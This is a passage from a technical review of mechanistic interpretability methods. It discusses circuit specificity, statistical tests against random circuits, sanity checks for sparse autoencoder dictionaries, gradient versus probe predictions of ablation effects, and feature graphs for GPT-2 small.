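The specificity test assumes that a task's circuit should be specific to that task. Li and Subramani note that this may be wrong because training may produce general mechanisms that many behaviours share, which may help models generalise. They cite earlier work in which 78% of the attention heads in an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

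The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small fits this view, since its induction heads and head 10.7 also work on ordinary text. A head-level circuit can therefore correctly explain how the model chooses "Mary" and still fail a specificity test. The failure does show that editing those heads to change how the model handles names would also affect other behaviour.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

A comparison with random circuits is more informative when researchers state in advance what would count as failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) provides formal tests of three criteria. The circuit should perform about as well as the full model, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. Each criterion has a strict test. The first two also have flexible tests in which the researcher chooses the null hypothesis, such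 as a statement about how the circuit's faithfulness ranks among random circuits.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits of its size. Under this hypothesis, the probability that the candidate beats all n random circuits in a sample is at most 0.9ⁿ, which is 12% for 20 circuits and 0.5% for 50. Beating 20 out of 20 is therefore still fairly weak evidence that the candidate belongs in the top tenth.

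The choice of random circuits determines how demanding the test is. A few randomly chosen connections may not form a complete path from the input to the output, and then almost any working circuit will beat them. Random circuits that include the early MLP blocks and connect the input to the output would be much harder to beat. Passing the test also doesn't show that the circuit is unique. EAP-IG and RelP could each find a circuit that beats nearly all random ones, even if the two circuits share few units.

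### Testing the dictionary itself

The tests so far take the units as given. When the units are SAE features, a reviewer can also ask whether the results depend on what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained with parts held at or near their random starting values.

Tests on synthetic data with known features give one reason to doubt attributions based on SAE features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth,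 TopK, recovered 43%.

They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their causal test was to edit one fact about a city. For example, they transferred some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French. They trained a mask to choose which features to transfer. The score is the average of two rates: how often the intended attribute changes, and how often the other attributes stay the same. These are the results for one SAE design with about 160 active features per token, where a range covers two ways of drawing the random values:

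| What training could change | Variance explained | Accuracy of a classifier using one feature | Causal-editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Everything, but directions had to stay near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Everything except the features' directions | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Everything except the weights that determine when features are active | 0.11 to 0.48 | 0.61 to 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.64 |

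The partly random dictionary in the second row matched the ordinary SAE on causal editing. Its 0.01 advantage is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviation about 0.04 to 0.05). A language model could also describe the partly random dictionary's features almost as well as the ordinary SAE's, with a score of 0.88 against 0.90.

How random were those directions? The constraint was a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. If r is the random start and t is a useful direction at right angles to it, training can reach

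w = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves room for a great deal of learning, and the third row shows that fully random directions do much worse. On the other hand, tightening the constraint to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with t, still gave an editing score of 0.68.

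At layer 19 of the same model, the ordinary and partly random SAEs both scored 0.51, and in Llama 3 8B they scored 0.53 and 0.52. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, since it never changes the intended attribute and never disturbs the others. Both methods barely edit at all in these settings, so their similar scores are not informative.

The experiment shows that a good causal-editing score doesn't establish that an SAE found the model's own features. When a trained mask selects from tens of thousands of directions, many different dictionaries may contain a combination that produces the edit. The experiment doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising evaluation methods, not SAEs as such. They also didn't test feature circuits. The equivalent check for IOI would be to build a circuit from a partly random dictionary and see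 whether it is as small and faithful as the original, which would go beyond the random-direction baseline of Makelov and colleagues.

### Predicting interventions from activations

Many researchers find features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a simple case in which the correlation is misleading. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly across those prompts, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

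More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two coordinates never vary separately in natural prompts. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that when an intervention moves an activation in a direction that natural prompts don't cover, researchers can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect from activations and outputs unless they know something more about the model. Gradients supply the missing information because they come from the model's own computation.

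One study tested two ways of predicting the effect of ablating each SAE feature. One used a linear probe fitted to activations and outputs, and the other used the gradient, as in attribution patching. The study covered GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one residual-stream SAE per model and eleven tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI). Features were selected on 7,063 prompts, and effects were measured on another 1,755.

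Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance (50%) partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt. In IOI, that would include any feature active only at the second "John".

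The probes also greatly overestimated effect sizes. When the researchers steered the model slightly along features with large probe coefficients, the typical response was about 1/130 to 1/400 of what the probe implied.

For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

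Gradient scores predicted the effect of steering well up to each feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A counterfactual patch usually stays within the normal range of activations, so this problem should affect it less than it affects strong steering.

Activation can still help find candidate features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features of Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and in most variants of its prompts. The four tasks were copying from a repeated sequence, assigning labels by rules given in the prompt, completing rules about made-up categories, and translation. They ablated each selected set at the last token and compared the effect with that of ablating 20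 random sets of the same size, matched for activation frequency and strength.

Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than the control ablations did on average, for all four tasks and all three SAE designs. In one case, ablating nine features reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while the control ablations reduced it to 93.6% on average. In the weakest case, accuracy on copying was 95.7% after the targeted ablation and 98.3% after the controls.

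Hoang and colleagues showed that activation can identify a set of features that matters, but not what each feature in the set does. Guo and colleagues asked the harder question of what each feature does, and their results are compatible with that finding. When Guo and colleagues ablated the features one at a time and compared the changes in all the model's logits, only 3 of 239 features pushed the output in nearly the same direction across prompts. For most of the others, the changes fitted none of the patterns they tested for or were too scattered to summarise.

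On IOI, a feature that helps to copy a name might raise the logit of "Mary" in one sentence and of "Alice" in another. Its average effect on the logit of "Mary" could then be close to zero even if its average effect on the logit difference is large, because the logit difference is measured relative to the right answer in each sentence.

### A graph of real effects that explains little

A feature graph can contain real causes without explaining how the model arrived at its answer. In *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits* (July 2025), Udell tried to explain individual predictions with the method of Marks and colleagues. Udell's standard was that each node and edge should add to the explanation, beginning with the feature that contributes most to the final prediction.

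For five prompts, that feature was:

| Prompt | Most probable next token | Description of the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" | "Question" |
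| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" | Code |

Udell counts only the first and fourth as matching the prediction. This is strict, since a feature for the surnames of famous Michaels is at least relevant to "Jordan". The results were worse at the earlier steps. Two of the three strongest inputs to the closing-parenthesis feature had no clear meaning, and the third represented casual exclamations. The "question" feature also had two unclear inputs and the same exclamation feature.

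Ablating features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the output, so the method did find something real. The complaint was that the graphs don't show "the reasons why" the model writes what it does into the residual stream. A high faithfulness score wouldn't resolve this complaint, because faithfulness only measures whether the selected units reproduce the output, and they can do so even if nobody can follow the steps between them.

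The study covered only five prompts and a handful of top-ranked nodes, and it explained single prompts instead of counterfactual pairs. The use of single prompts may be why the same uninformative features appeared in two unrelated graphs. A feature that is equally active in both prompts of a pair scores zero, so a comparison would have removed many features that respond to text in general. Udell concludes instead that explanatory circuits probably need units that span several layers, like the cross-layer transcoders in Anthropic's account of two-digit addition.
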